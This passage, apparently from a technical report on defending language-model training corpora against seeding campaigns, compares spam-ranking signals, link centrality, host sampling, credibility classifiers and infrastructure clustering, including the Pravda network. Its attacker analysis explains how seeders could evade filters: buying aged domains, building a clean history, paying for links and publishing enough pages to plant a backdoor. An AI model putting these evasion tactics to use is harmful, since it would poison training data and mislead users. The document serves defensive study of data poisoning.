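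TrustRank did much less well at lower scores. A cutoff below the tenth TrustRank band kept 55 percent of the good sites, and 86 percent of the sites it kept were good, only slightly more than the 82 percent in the whole sample. By these figures, the cutoff would remove about 80 of the 135 spam sites and about 275 of the 613 good ones. A high TrustRank score is therefore decent evidence that a site is reputable, but a low score is little evidence either way.

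More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links and scored zero, good and bad alike. The team thought this acceptable because such sites rank low in search results anyway. That reasoning doesn't hold for a training corpus, where a page with no incoming links counts as much as any other unless the developer decides otherwise. Gyöngyi also couldn't assess 43 sites, mainly East Asian ones, for lack of a translation. A developer that relies on vetted seeds will have the same problem in any language its reviewers can't read.

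### Combining links with content

Castillo, Donato and colleagues (2006), in *Know your Neighbors*, found that the ratio of a host's TrustRank to its PageRank separated spam from normal hosts better than most signals, but had a false positive rate of around 25 percent when used alone. They therefore trained a classifier on 236 measurements per host, of which 140 concerned links and 96 content, such as title length, how far the text could be compressed and how many popular search terms it contained. For the training labels, volunteers classified 2,725 British hosts as spam or normal, spending about five minutes on each. Another 3,106 hosts counted as normal without inspection because their addresses belonged to public bodies such as universities, schools and the police.

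| Evidence used | Spam hosts detected | Normal hosts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 64.9% | 3.7% |
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% |
| Both | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Both, plus predictions for linked hosts | 88.4% | 6.3% |

For the last row, the team took the classifier's first predictions, gave each host the average prediction for the hosts it was linked with, and trained again, twice. This worked because spam hosts got most of their links from other spam hosts.

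Using links as well as content to detect spam caught considerably more of it, but also raised false positives by about half. The combination reached 0.723 on the F-measure, a standard score that combines precision with the share of spam detected, against 0.683 for content alone. A developer who cares more about keeping legitimate text than catching spam might still prefer content alone.

False positives matter more when the base rate is low. Spam accounted for 22 percent of the labels in this collection. Suppose instead that 1 percent of hosts belonged to a seeding campaign and that the best classifier worked as well on them as on spam. Of 10,000 hosts, it would flag 88 of the 100 campaign hosts and 624 of the 9,900 others, so about seven in eight flagged hosts would be legitimate. Reviewers could use these flags to decide which hosts to check, but the flags are not accurate enough for automatic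 deletion.

The classifier might not work as well on a campaign, either. An earlier study reached an F-measure of 0.877 on different data with nearly the same content features. Castillo and colleagues reached only 0.683, and they attributed the drop to the spam in their collection, which read much more like normal pages. Language models now make it easy to produce such text, so content features like these would probably do even worse today.

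### Google's rules since 2024

In March 2024 Google announced three spam policies, set out in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). Each policy has a fairly close counterpart in seeding campaigns.

- **Scaled content abuse** is the production of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. An older rule covered automatically generated text, but it isn't always clear whether a machine wrote a page, so the new rule applies however the pages came about. Bulk publishing by a seeding campaign looks much the same.
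- **Expired domain abuse** means buying a lapsed domain to exploit its past reputation. Google's example is casino content on a domain that once belonged to a medical site. A developer who keeps a list of trusted hosts is exposed to this whenever a host on the list changes hands.
- **Site reputation abuse** means placing outside material on an established site, with little oversight by its owner, so that the material benefits from the site's ranking. Paid press releases can borrow a host's standing in a corpus in the same way.

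All three definitions depend on purpose, which Google has to infer. For example, Google allows an advertorial that a newspaper runs for its regular readers, but not a similar one meant to manipulate rankings.

Google enforces the policies through automated systems and manual actions, which are penalties that a human reviewer applies to a site or a section of it. Google notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), moving penalized pages to another subdomain of the same site does not resolve the problem, and Google may treat the move as circumvention and penalize more of the site. The same rule makes sense for a corpus, because an operator who controls the whole domain can easily evade a block on a single host.

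Google updates its automated spam defenses in bursts. It released at least four spam updates in 2026. The June update took about two days to roll out, according to Google's status dashboard, and the August one took less than three. A September update did not finish until October (Schwartz, *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*, 2026). Core updates, Google's general revisions of its ranking system, take longer to roll out. The latest ended on 24 November after 14 days (Schwartz, *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out*, 2026).

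The August update had a large effect. Seoteric's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* reports data from SE Ranking, a company that tracks search results, on 100,000 search terms. During the update, 16.71 percent of pages in the top ten fell out of the top hundred for the same term, compared with 9.2 percent in an ordinary five-day period. We can't tell from these figures how much of what disappeared was spam.

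### Legitimate sites that lose out

The complaint from news publishers went furthest. They commonly earn income from sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, and a manual action can remove a section from search almost overnight, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

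Google partly gave way. According to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions under this policy stopped affecting results for people searching from the European Economic Area (EEA) on 30 August, though they still apply elsewhere. In the EEA, Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Eligible publishers can take a dispute to mediation if reconsideration fails.

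Small independent sites have much less leverage, and outsiders can't count how many of them Google demotes by mistake. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* reports that Google would not say what share of searches the update affected. PPC Land observed that Google published no list of targets for its August update either. Pages also drop out of the results all the time without an update, so the owner of a small site often can't tell a penalty from an ordinary change in ranking. Be Found Online's *Google August 2026 Spam Update Explained* warns site owners that a fall in ranking does not prove a violation.

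Even sites that fix the problem recover slowly. Google told Search Engine Roundtable that recovery can take many months after a spam update. A small publisher that depends on search traffic for its income may go out of business in that time, so if Google penalized it by mistake, the correction may come too late.

### How far the precedent carries over

Search engines fight spam under conditions that developers of language models mostly lack.

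| | Search ranking | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a page is bad | Clicks and complaints about that page | Tests of the finished model, which rarely point to a document |
| Time needed to demote a page | Days | None before training; afterwards, the wait for the next model |
| Correcting a wrongful penalty | Possible, but often takes months | Possible only in the next corpus |
| Influence of an obscure page | Very small, because few people see it | The same as any other page, unless the developer changes its weight |
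| What the attacker can see | The page's current rank | The behavior of a model released months later |

A search engine can rank pages roughly, then adjust the ranking based on what people click. AI developers don't have this data, which is a serious disadvantage because they have to judge text without knowing how readers responded to it. The finished model's answers are little help, since they draw on many documents at once.

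Search engines can also work well while ignoring most of the web. TrustRank only has to get the top results right, and it does that well. A seeding campaign aimed at a data void uses pages with few links and few readers, and TrustRank could not separate good sites from bad among such pages. Applying it unchanged to training data would protect well-covered topics, which need it least, and would discard many small legitimate sites.

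Developers have an advantage that search engines lacked, because seeders should adapt more slowly than spammers did. Spammers can check their ranking every day and quickly learn which changes work. Seeders usually have to wait for a new model, and even then they can't easily tell whether pages that had no effect were left out of the corpus or included but outweighed. However, a campaign that can test its pages against a published pipeline would lose less time.

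The practices that don't depend on watching users carry over best. Developers can combine several weak signals, judge the sponsored section of a newspaper separately from its reporting, and reset a host's reputation when its domain changes owner. They can also copy Google's reconsideration process, but the review has to happen before training, because restoring a page afterward doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Developers therefore need to keep the excluded pages, with the reason for each exclusion, instead of deleting them during filtering.

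## Weighting sources by reputation and links

A developer who doubts a website can sample it less often instead of removing it. Developers often sample reference works more than ordinary pages, and the same method can give each host its own sampling rate. The hard part is finding a score that separates a campaign's hosts from the millions of small, legitimate ones that look much like them in a crawl.

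### From a score to a sampling weight

Each document inherits its host's score, and the developer chooses a rule that turns the score into a weight w, the average number of times training uses the document. A weight of 3 means three times, and a weight of 0.1 means one chance in ten of appearing at all. If n(h) pages from host h survive filtering, then

share of the corpus from host h = n(h) × w(h) / Σ n(j) × w(j)

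where the sum covers all hosts. The page count is in the formula, so a host can roughly double its share by publishing twice as much, unless the developer lowers the weight as the count rises.

A backdoor seems to need a fixed number of documents, so a weight of 0.1 has about the same effect on it as cutting each document's chance of inclusion to a tenth. If that chance would otherwise be 1 percent, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the corpus would have to publish 250,000 instead of 25,000. At its estimated rate, the Pravda network would need about 25 days instead of two and a half, so downweighting would slow such an operator but not stop it.

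For a false claim, the balance of text on the topic probably matters more. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages on an obscure subject, of which 700 are seeded and 300 genuine:

| Weight of seeded pages | Weight of genuine pages | Seeded share of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 23% |

In a data void, where little has been written about a topic, much of the genuine text is likely to be on small hosts, as the seeded text is. Lowering the score of all small hosts equally therefore does little to reduce the seeded share of text on that topic. A useful score has to distinguish small hosts that publish genuine text from those used for seeding.

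The developer also has to decide what counts as one source. A domain owner can create unlimited subdomains, and each looks like a new host. Nagel (2017), in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017*, reported that 300,000 spam domains held 2.25 billion of the 5.1 billion hosts in Common Crawl's link graph, though they supplied less than 2 percent of the crawled pages. Scoring whole domains avoids this problem, but it gives everyone who publishes on a shared platform the same score. In the same release, all blogs under blogspot.com counted as one domain. A sensible compromise is to score by domain, except on platforms that offer subdomains to the public, where each subdomain is scored separately.

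### Lists, ratings, traffic and age

| Signal | Evidence behind it | Hosts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Earlier investigations | Known campaign sites |
| Expert rating | Reviews of a site's journalism | Thousands of news sites |
| Traffic | Estimated visits | Mostly well-visited sites |
| Domain age | Registration records | Most domains |
| Harmonic centrality | Links from other sites | Every host in the link graph |
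| Quality of sampled pages | A classifier's scores for a few pages | Every crawled host with text |
| Learned credibility model | Links, text and labeled examples | Hosts with enough links or text |

Blocklists are the most precise of these signals but also the slowest, because someone has to expose a campaign before its sites can be listed. They also miss copies of the campaign's text on other hosts, and such copies made up most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found.

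Expert ratings cover more sites. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes two rating organizations. NewsGuard applies nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, and the study treats a total below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale, where 7 or more means low or very low reliability. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) found in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that raters largely agree with each other. A developer therefore probably loses little by choosing one set over another, though the raters could share blind spots.

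The bigger problem is that ratings cover so few domains. Lin and colleagues' combined set has 11,520 domains, while the monthly link graphs in *CrediBench*, by Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025), have between 45 and 51 million. About one domain in 4,000 is therefore rated, and nearly all the rated domains are news sites. A new site, or one that presents itself as a health guide or a product review, has no rating. The weight a developer gives to unrated hosts therefore affects far more of the corpus than the ratings do.

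Traffic data would have exposed the Pravda network, whose sites had few readers relative to how much they published. But it would also mark down most of the web, which has few readers too. Domain age works about half the time on the same network. Until mid-2025, a rule that reduced the weight of domains under two years old would have applied to most of the first sites VIGINUM examined, but it would have missed the network's older sites.

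### Harmonic centrality

Links offer evidence about far more hosts than ratings do. Common Crawl publishes PageRank for every domain in its graph, but ranks domains by another measure, harmonic centrality, which also guides its decisions about which hosts to crawl and how deeply. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define it for a host x as

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum covers every other host y, and d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A host that links directly to x adds 1, a host two links away adds 1/2, and a host with no path to x adds 0.

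The five-page web that illustrated TrustRank shows how the measure behaves when the newspaper's sponsored article links to the farm's target.

| Page | Harmonic centrality before the article | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Newspaper | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| New blog | 0 | 0 |
| Farm target | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| Farm's supporting page | 1.00 | 2.08 |

One link makes the farm's target the most central page of the five. In a web of any size, a single link from host c to host x guarantees x more than half of c's score. Any host that reaches c in d steps reaches x in at most d + 1, so it adds at least 1/(d + 1) to x's score, which is at least half of the 1/d it adds to c's. Host c itself adds another 1. PageRank has no such guarantee, because a page divides the score it passes on among all its links.

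Link farms do little to raise a site's harmonic centrality, which is the sum of 1/distance over every domain that can reach it. In a graph of 50 million domains that all reach a national newspaper in four steps, the newspaper scores 12.5 million. A thousand new domains that link to a seeder's site add at most 1,000 to its score, while one link from the newspaper raises it to at least 10 million. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes harmonic centrality as harder to game than PageRank, which is true of link farms but not of a paid link on a well-connected site.

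Boldi and Vigna introduced harmonic centrality, which met all their axioms for a good centrality measure, while none of the classic measures they compared did. One of the axioms is score monotonicity, which *Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* (2025) defines as requiring that a new link to a node always raise its score. This property is reasonable for describing a network, but it means that every extra link helps a seeder at least a little. The scores are also public, so a seeder can check how much a link helped without waiting for a new model.

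Some evidence supports using measures of this family to avoid ordinary spam. *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls* compared rankings on two academic crawls of 6.3 billion and 1 billion pages. Methods that trace incoming links back step by step from each domain did decisively better than PageRank and TrustRank.

### Do link scores pick better training data?

DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 benchmark for comparing ways of building training sets from a fixed pool of web text, provided an early test of selecting sources by links. The DCLM team sorted documents into five equal groups by the PageRank of their hosts and trained models on each group. According to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), no group produced better models than a random sample did.

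In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) made better use of links by selecting training data from both the most and the least central hosts. Their method, WebGraphMix, scores hosts mainly by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. Facebook has one of the highest scores, and personal writing sites and small company pages have some of the lowest. Every document takes its host's score. The team drew half of the training set from each end of the scale, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens, and tested it on 23 tasks.

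| Training data | Average on all tasks | Science and factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.8% | 34.2% |
| Highest scores on a PageRank-like measure | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Central and peripheral hosts, 1:1 | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Best pages by a quality classifier | 42.3% | 38.9% |
| Quality classifier and 1:1 mix combined | 43.8% | 39.7% |

The gain from links alone is smaller than the gain from a quality classifier alone, although the two seem to add up. The gain from links is also fragile, since the best mixture beat random sampling by only 0.1 points with a model of about 400 million parameters. The 1:1 mixture had the best result among several ratios and two centrality measures, so some of its 1.6-point lead may be luck. Mixtures with a quarter and three quarters of their text from central hosts reached 40.5 and 41.0 percent, respectively.

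For defense against seeding, the results for the most and least connected hosts matter more than the average. Text from peripheral hosts alone raised the score on factual knowledge from 34.2 to 35.4 percent, while text from central hosts alone lowered it to 33.9. Giving central hosts much more weight would therefore probably reduce a model's factual knowledge. But the mixture that performed best takes half its text from the least connected hosts, and a new campaign site starts out as one of these. A developer who adopted that mixture for its benchmark scores would probably sample such a site more often than under uniform sampling.

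Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, tested harmonic centrality by simulating crawls over about 3 million pages that Common Crawl had already fetched from 532,628 hosts. Each simulated crawl could collect 10 percent of the pages, and Ostendorff counted how many of those were high quality according to ten classifiers, six for general quality and four for topics such as science. Visiting the most central hosts first collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting hosts in random order, depending on the classifier. A hypothetical crawler that knew every host's share of good pages in advance collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many as the random order. Hosts therefore differ greatly in quality, and centrality identifies very little of the difference. The central-first crawl also produced a narrower corpus, covering 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) compared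 with 422 for the random one.

Language partly explains the weak correlation. The DCLM classifier was trained on English examples and gives non-English hosts a median score of 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for English hosts. Centrality also varies with language, so a correlation across all hosts partly reflects which languages they use. Among English hosts alone, every classifier's scores rise with centrality, but the strongest correlation is only 0.24. A developer who uses centrality should compare hosts within a language, and even then should expect only a weak relationship with classifier scores.

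Pages on less central domains are more likely to contain AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank and estimated that in August 2026, 11.6 percent of pages in the most central tier contained text that AI had generated or edited, against 27.5 percent in the least central. Giving peripheral hosts less weight would therefore remove some AI text. But nearly three quarters of the pages in the lowest tier contain none, and most of the AI text presumably comes from ordinary businesses rather than campaigns. The two lowest tiers also hold 70.5 percent of all pages, so penalizing them would affect most of the corpus.

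### Judging a host by a few of its pages

If links say little about a host's quality, a developer can read some of its pages instead. This works only if pages on one host resemble each other. Ostendorff measured the resemblance with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between hosts / (variance between hosts + variance within hosts)

An ICC of 1 would mean that every page on a host gets the same score, and an ICC of 0 would mean that knowing the host doesn't help predict the score. The ICC ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 across the ten classifiers, so differences between hosts account for roughly half the variation in quality scores.

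The ICC also determines how much to trust a small sample. For the average of m pages, the reliability is

R = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.5, R is 0.5 for one page, 0.75 for three and 0.95 for twenty. A standard way to use R is to weight the host's own average by R and the average for all hosts by 1 − R. If three sampled pages average 0.9 and the average for all hosts is 0.3, the host's score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. A new host therefore starts near the overall average, and its weight rises or falls as evidence accumulates, which is fairer than starting it at zero.

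Three pages predict the quality of a host's other pages moderately well. Ostendorff compared the share of high-quality pages in a small sample with the share among the host's remaining pages and found a rank correlation of 0.53 for three pages and 0.57 for five. Sampling more than 15 or 20 pages improved the prediction very little. A simulated crawler that sampled three pages per host and then fetched everything from the best hosts collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as one that crawled all hosts to the same shallow depth. This advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the crawl budget grew.

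A correlation of 0.53 still leaves many hosts with the wrong score. The scores are accurate enough to set a crawl budget, where errors average out, but not to justify excluding a particular site. Ostendorff also notes that Common Crawl selected the pages, so three pages may not be enough for other hosts or for pages outside those crawls.

For a developer who has already crawled everything, sampling pages from each host makes more expensive checks practical. A small classifier can score every page in a corpus, but a large language model or a human reviewer cannot read them all. Reading three pages per host may be practical, at least for hosts that supply many pages on sensitive topics. The model or reviewer could look for unsupported claims or copied state media, which ordinary quality classifiers do not measure.

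### Models that predict credibility

CrediBench trains models to predict how credible a domain is. Kondrup and colleagues built monthly link graphs from Common Crawl for the period around the 2024 US election and added text from the domains' pages. One task was to predict the combined expert score, from 0 to 1, of the 11,520 news domains. The other was to classify about 663,000 domains as credible or not. The table gives the best result for each kind of evidence on the December 2024 graph.

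| Evidence | Average error on news scores | Accuracy at credible or not |
|---|---|---|
| None (same answer for every domain) | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| A language model that gets only the domain name | 0.162 | 52.8% |
| Simple link statistics | 0.145 | 56.0% |
| Links, with a neural network | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Text and links | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Text and links over three months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

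Kondrup and colleagues' main result is that error fell from 0.162 to 0.107 and accuracy rose from 56 to 85 percent. The error comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because a baseline of 0.162 is hardly better than giving every site the average score. Compared with simple link statistics, error fell by about a quarter. Text contributed most of the predictive power for news scores, and using three months of data instead of one helped little. Combining text with links did help a great deal on the classification task.

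The labels for that task are a poor match for seeding campaigns. About 650,000 of the domains come from collections of phishing sites and legitimate sites for comparison. Phishing sites imitate banks and other services to steal passwords, and they tend to disappear quickly. Only 4,818 of the labeled domains, about 0.7 percent, come from misinformation lists, and 2,221 of those are labeled "unreliable". If the test set has the same proportions, a model could misclassify every domain from those lists and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

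The team tested whether labels for one kind of site help a model identify other kinds. A model trained only on phishing labels scored 76.4 percent on the full test set, close to the 77.4 percent for a comparable model trained on all labels. A model trained only on misinformation labels scored 47.1 percent, about the same as random guessing. Since phishing collections dominate the test set too, this shows that misinformation sites are a poor guide to phishing sites. It remains unknown whether a model trained mostly on phishing can recognize propaganda. The news-score task is closer to what a developer needs, but it covers established outlets that experts had already rated.

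Models that use only links also lose accuracy quickly. One trained on October's graph was right 73.0 percent of the time in October and 47.5 percent in November. A model that also used text hardly changed, with accuracy of 81.4 and 81.2 percent. The team attributes the links-only model's drop to turnover in the graph, where only 19 percent of links appeared in all three months. The pipeline also drops domains with fewer than three links by default, so developers would need other evidence about the most isolated sites.

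The classifier is much too weak to exclude sites by itself. Even if it correctly classified 85 percent of campaign domains and 85 percent of legitimate ones, about 19 of every 20 domains it flagged would be legitimate if only 1 percent of all domains belonged to campaigns. When most flags are wrong, giving flagged domains a graded weight does less harm than banning them.

### Why a good score is not resistance to a campaign

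None of these experiments included an opponent. Badoni and colleagues measured accuracy on general benchmarks, which would barely change if a corpus gained or lost a few thousand pages on one politician. Ostendorff measured how classifiers rate text's usefulness for training, which is little indication of whether the text is true. Kondrup and colleagues came closest by measuring credibility, but the owners of the existing sites they used had no reason to fool the model. Once a score affects what enters a corpus, seeders have a reason to raise it. Host scores also don't filter out text that outsiders add to reputable sites, such as the comments that Graf and colleagues studied.

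A seeder can get a better score by buying a domain with a good history or by publishing good pages first to build that history, and each tactic weakens a different signal.

| Signal | After buying an old domain | After a period of good pages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | No entry yet | No entry yet |
| Expert rating | Old rating stands until the next review | First rating may be favorable |
| Traffic | Falls if readers leave | Rises only if readers come |
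| Domain age | Carries over unless the registration lapsed | Rises with waiting |
| Harmonic centrality | Carries over while old links remain | Rises if other sites link to the pages |
| Quality of sampled pages | Depends on whether the sample includes new pages | High |
| Learned credibility model | Links carry over, text does not | Probably high |

Buying an existing domain costs money for each site, but the buyer gets its age and links immediately. Link scores will be slow to reflect the change of owner. Ostendorff found that hosts' centrality ranks correlated at 0.85 or more with their ranks about 15 months later. That figure covers hosts in general, not those that changed owners. But other sites seldom remove old links, so a purchased domain could keep much of its centrality for a year or longer.

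Developers can respond by scoring each period of a host's ownership separately. A new registration date, a gap in the crawl record, a move to another server, and a sudden change of language, topic or page template all suggest a new owner. Each also has innocent causes, since businesses often redesign their sites and change hosting companies, so it makes sense to require several together. Pages from before the change then keep the old weight, and later pages start from the default for unknown hosts. An honest buyer's pages get less weight for a while, but the developer doesn't have to discard any of them.

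An attacker can defeat any score that the developer calculates only once by publishing good pages first, which mainly takes time. Even a fresh sample can miss the seeded pages on a mixed site. If a tenth of a host's pages are seeded, three random pages will include none of them 73 percent of the time, and twenty will include none 12 percent of the time. It is therefore worth sampling more pages from hosts that publish a lot, and drawing the sample from pages added since the last crawl.

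Limiting how much a host's old record counts also helps. Suppose a host has 1,000 old pages with an average quality of 0.9, and twelve newly sampled pages average 0.2. If every page counts equally, the host still scores 0.89. If the old record counts for no more than three pages, the score drops to (3 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.2) / 15 = 0.34. But this only works when the seeded pages score worse than the good ones. If a language model wrote both equally well, the score won't change, and the developer has to look for evidence that the host belongs to a larger network.

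## Finding networks of websites that hide a common operator

One operator can run hundreds of websites that look independent. Even if their articles differ, the sites often share a server, a page template or an advertising account, because setting these up separately for each site takes time and money. A developer who finds these shared features can treat the whole group as one source when weighting or capping its text in the training data.

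The procedure has four steps:

1. During the crawl, record each host's domain registration, security certificate, hosting, page template and any account numbers in its code. A security certificate is the file that lets a browser open an encrypted connection, and it lists the domains it covers. The account numbers include IDs that site owners paste into their pages to count visitors or sell advertising.
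2. Count how many hosts share each value, and link two hosts if they share a rare one.
3. Treat each set of connected hosts as a cluster. One mistaken link can merge two unrelated groups, so check any link that alone holds a cluster together.
4. Send the clusters to human reviewers, starting with those that supply the most text.

### What to save during the crawl

An ordinary crawl collects only part of this evidence.

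| Evidence | Where it comes from | In a standard crawl? |
|---|---|---|
| Page template, outgoing links, account numbers in the page | Raw HTML | Yes, until text extraction discards it |
| IP address and server response headers | The exchange with the server | Usually |
| Favicon and script files | Separate files on the site | Usually not |
| List of authorized advertising sellers (ads.txt) | Separate file on the site | Usually not |
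| Security certificate | The encrypted connection, or public certificate logs | No |
| Registration date, registrar and owner | Domain registration records | No |

A developer can look up some of the missing data later, but many sites will be gone by then. For *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) gathered 758 sites that posed as news outlets but violated journalistic standards. Of these, 575 were already offline or had turned into something else. Web archives, certificate logs and a commercial registration database yielded enough technical data for only 368 of the 575.

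Some evidence is also harder to get than it used to be. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, notes that privacy services and data protection law now hide the names of many domain owners. Content delivery networks such as Cloudflare, which sit between a site and its visitors, hide the site's real IP address. Platforms such as Wix and Substack use much the same page code for all their customers' sites.

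### Why a rare value is strong evidence

Suppose an operator runs 200 of the domains in a crawl, and all 200 use a hosting company that serves 5 million domains. A domain picked at random from that company's customers has a 1 in 25,000 chance of belonging to the operator. Now suppose 100 of the operator's domains carry the same visitor-counting ID, and ten unrelated domains carry it too because their owners copied the page code. A domain picked at random from those 110 has a 91 percent chance of belonging to the operator.

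A simple score for a pair of hosts reflects this:

score = Σ log₁₀(N/k)

The sum covers every value the two hosts share, N is the number of hosts in the crawl, and k is the number of those hosts that have the value. In the example, the shared hosting company adds 1 point and the shared ID adds 5.7. Adding points makes sense only when the pieces of evidence are independent. A hosting company may give its customers the same IP address, certificate and response headers, so those three matches should count as one.

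The Information Laundromat, a tool from the Alliance for Securing Democracy and two partners, sorts the values that websites share into three tiers by how strongly they suggest a common operator. Account IDs, registration details and certificates are in the top tier, neighboring IP addresses and matching response headers in the second, and common page styles and publishing software in the third. According to its documentation, even a top-tier match can be misleading, because Cloudflare puts unrelated customers on one certificate. In the documentation's example, an analyst keeps the sites that share an advertising ID and drops those linked only through Cloudflare.

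According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the tool works better on a set of suspected sites than on a single one. Journalists have to find that set first, but a developer already has millions of hosts to compare and can count how rare each value is.

### How investigators tied the Pravda sites together

VIGINUM's investigation of the Pravda network followed much the same procedure by hand. VIGINUM matched the favicon that the Ukrainian and Western sites shared by comparing numerical fingerprints of the image. The 41 Ukrainian sites used three IP addresses in one block of about 250. VIGINUM requested the French Pravda site from each address in that block until one returned it, which revealed the site's real location. Both groups of sites also used the network of Reg.ru, a large Russian hosting company, but that alone would have been weak evidence because many unrelated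 sites use it too.

TigerWeb, the Crimean web developer behind the sites, still had a page on its own website with the name of one of them in its URL. Other evidence survived only in archived copies of some sites, whose footers showed the email address of TigerWeb's head in 2014 and the company's logo from 2016. VIGINUM found that someone had since replaced the email address with a generic one and removed the logo. An AI developer who compares only the latest version of each page would miss both clues, so older crawls are worth searching too.

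TigerWeb also builds websites for restaurants, sports businesses, medical companies and transport firms, and those sites openly display its logo. A developer who clustered sites by that logo would group innocent customers with the propaganda.

VIGINUM found weaker evidence linking TigerWeb to Inforos, a network that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. Both had registered very few domains between the end of 2013 and the end of 2018. VIGINUM found other technical similarities too, but it did not conclude that the two networks were directly connected.

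The network kept growing after VIGINUM exposed it, and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) reported a significant expansion within weeks. The operators also changed how they named their domains, which had combined "pravda-" with a country code. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, still linked the newer domains to TigerWeb through the sites' technical details. Lists of known hosts went out of date faster than those details did. In late 2024 and early 2025, the American Sunlight Project found many unreported subdomains while VIGINUM and DFRLab were publishing new lists.

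### Advertising accounts

Many sites that earn money from advertising publish an ads.txt file, which lists the companies allowed to sell their advertising space and the account number used with each. If two sites list the same account, that is strong evidence of common ownership only when the account is marked DIRECT, which means it belongs to the site's owner. Accounts marked RESELLER belong to intermediaries, which may serve many unrelated sites. Advertising companies publish a matching file, sellers.json, which can give the account holder's name.

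Papadogiannakis, Markatos and colleagues (2023), in *Who Funds Misinformation?*, collected these files from 1,044 fake news sites and 1,368 reliable ones. They also grouped 114,500 websites by their advertising and tracking accounts. The owners of fake news sites also ran sites about entertainment, business and politics. A cluster can therefore include ordinary sites, and sharing an owner with a fake news site is not enough to condemn them.

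Coverage is the weak point of this signal. Only 198 of the fake news sites, or 19 percent, had a valid ads.txt file in December 2021, compared with 46 percent of the reliable ones. Just over a year later, the number with a file had risen to 262, or 25 percent. The files that do exist contain a lot to compare, since the 198 sites had direct accounts with 27 advertising systems on average. But a campaign aimed at training corpora doesn't need readers or advertising income, so the signal should work better against commercial content farms than against state propaganda.

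Collecting ads.txt files takes little bandwidth or storage because they are plain text. The team's crawler also saved cookies, a screenshot and all network traffic for each home page, which came to about 31 gigabytes for some 2,400 sites. Doing the same for 50 million domains would take more than 600 terabytes, but a developer could request only the ads.txt files.

### Judging sites one at a time

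Hounsel and colleagues instead tried to predict from a site's infrastructure alone whether it spreads disinformation. If this worked, a developer could identify such a site before it published anything, and without finding other sites run by the same operator.

The team assembled 551 disinformation sites, 553 genuine news sites and 555 sites that carried no news. They described each with 33 features, of which 18 concerned the domain, nine the certificate and six the hosting. The most useful feature was whether the domain name contained a word such as "herald" or "tribune", which separated disinformation and genuine news sites from sites that carried no news. Disinformation sites more often used cheap registrars and mass-market hosting, while genuine news sites tended to have older domains. Domain features were the most useful group, and certificate features added little. The server's country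 helped little because most sites of all three kinds were in the United States.

The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It reached an AUC of 0.95 for disinformation sites, meaning it would score a randomly chosen disinformation site above a randomly chosen site of another kind 95 percent of the time.

The team then ran the classifier for five days on 1,326,151 websites, drawn from new registrations, new certificates and links on Twitter and Reddit. To check the results, they hand-labeled 100 sites from each predicted class, all of which had appeared on Twitter. Only about five of the 100 sites classified as disinformation were disinformation. With a sample that small, the true precision could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent.

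Hounsel and colleagues suggest three reasons for the drop. Disinformation sites are far rarer on the web than in their collection. Some of the training data was old. Only about 34 percent of the disinformation sites were still active, while all the news sites were, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize dead websites.

They still considered this precision good enough for plausible use, because a person can dismiss most false alarms quickly, and the pilot found two disinformation sites that nobody had reported. That judgment is reasonable for a system that suggests sites to human reviewers, but not for one that deletes them automatically.

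### The base rate, and what a cluster changes

Rarity alone could account for a fall of this size. If b is the base rate, d the share of campaign sites that a classifier detects and f the share of legitimate sites that it wrongly flags, then

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose that 1 site in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and that a classifier flags 90 percent of campaign sites and 2 percent of the others. Of 100,000 sites, it flags 90 of the 100 campaign sites and 1,998 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Its precision is 90 / 2,088, or about 4 percent. In a test collection where a third of the sites were disinformation, the same classifier would have a precision of 96 percent.

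Across 50 million domains, this classifier would raise about a million false alarms, far too many for people to check. Even if it detected every campaign site, its precision would rise only to 4.8 percent, because nearly all its errors are legitimate sites flagged by mistake.
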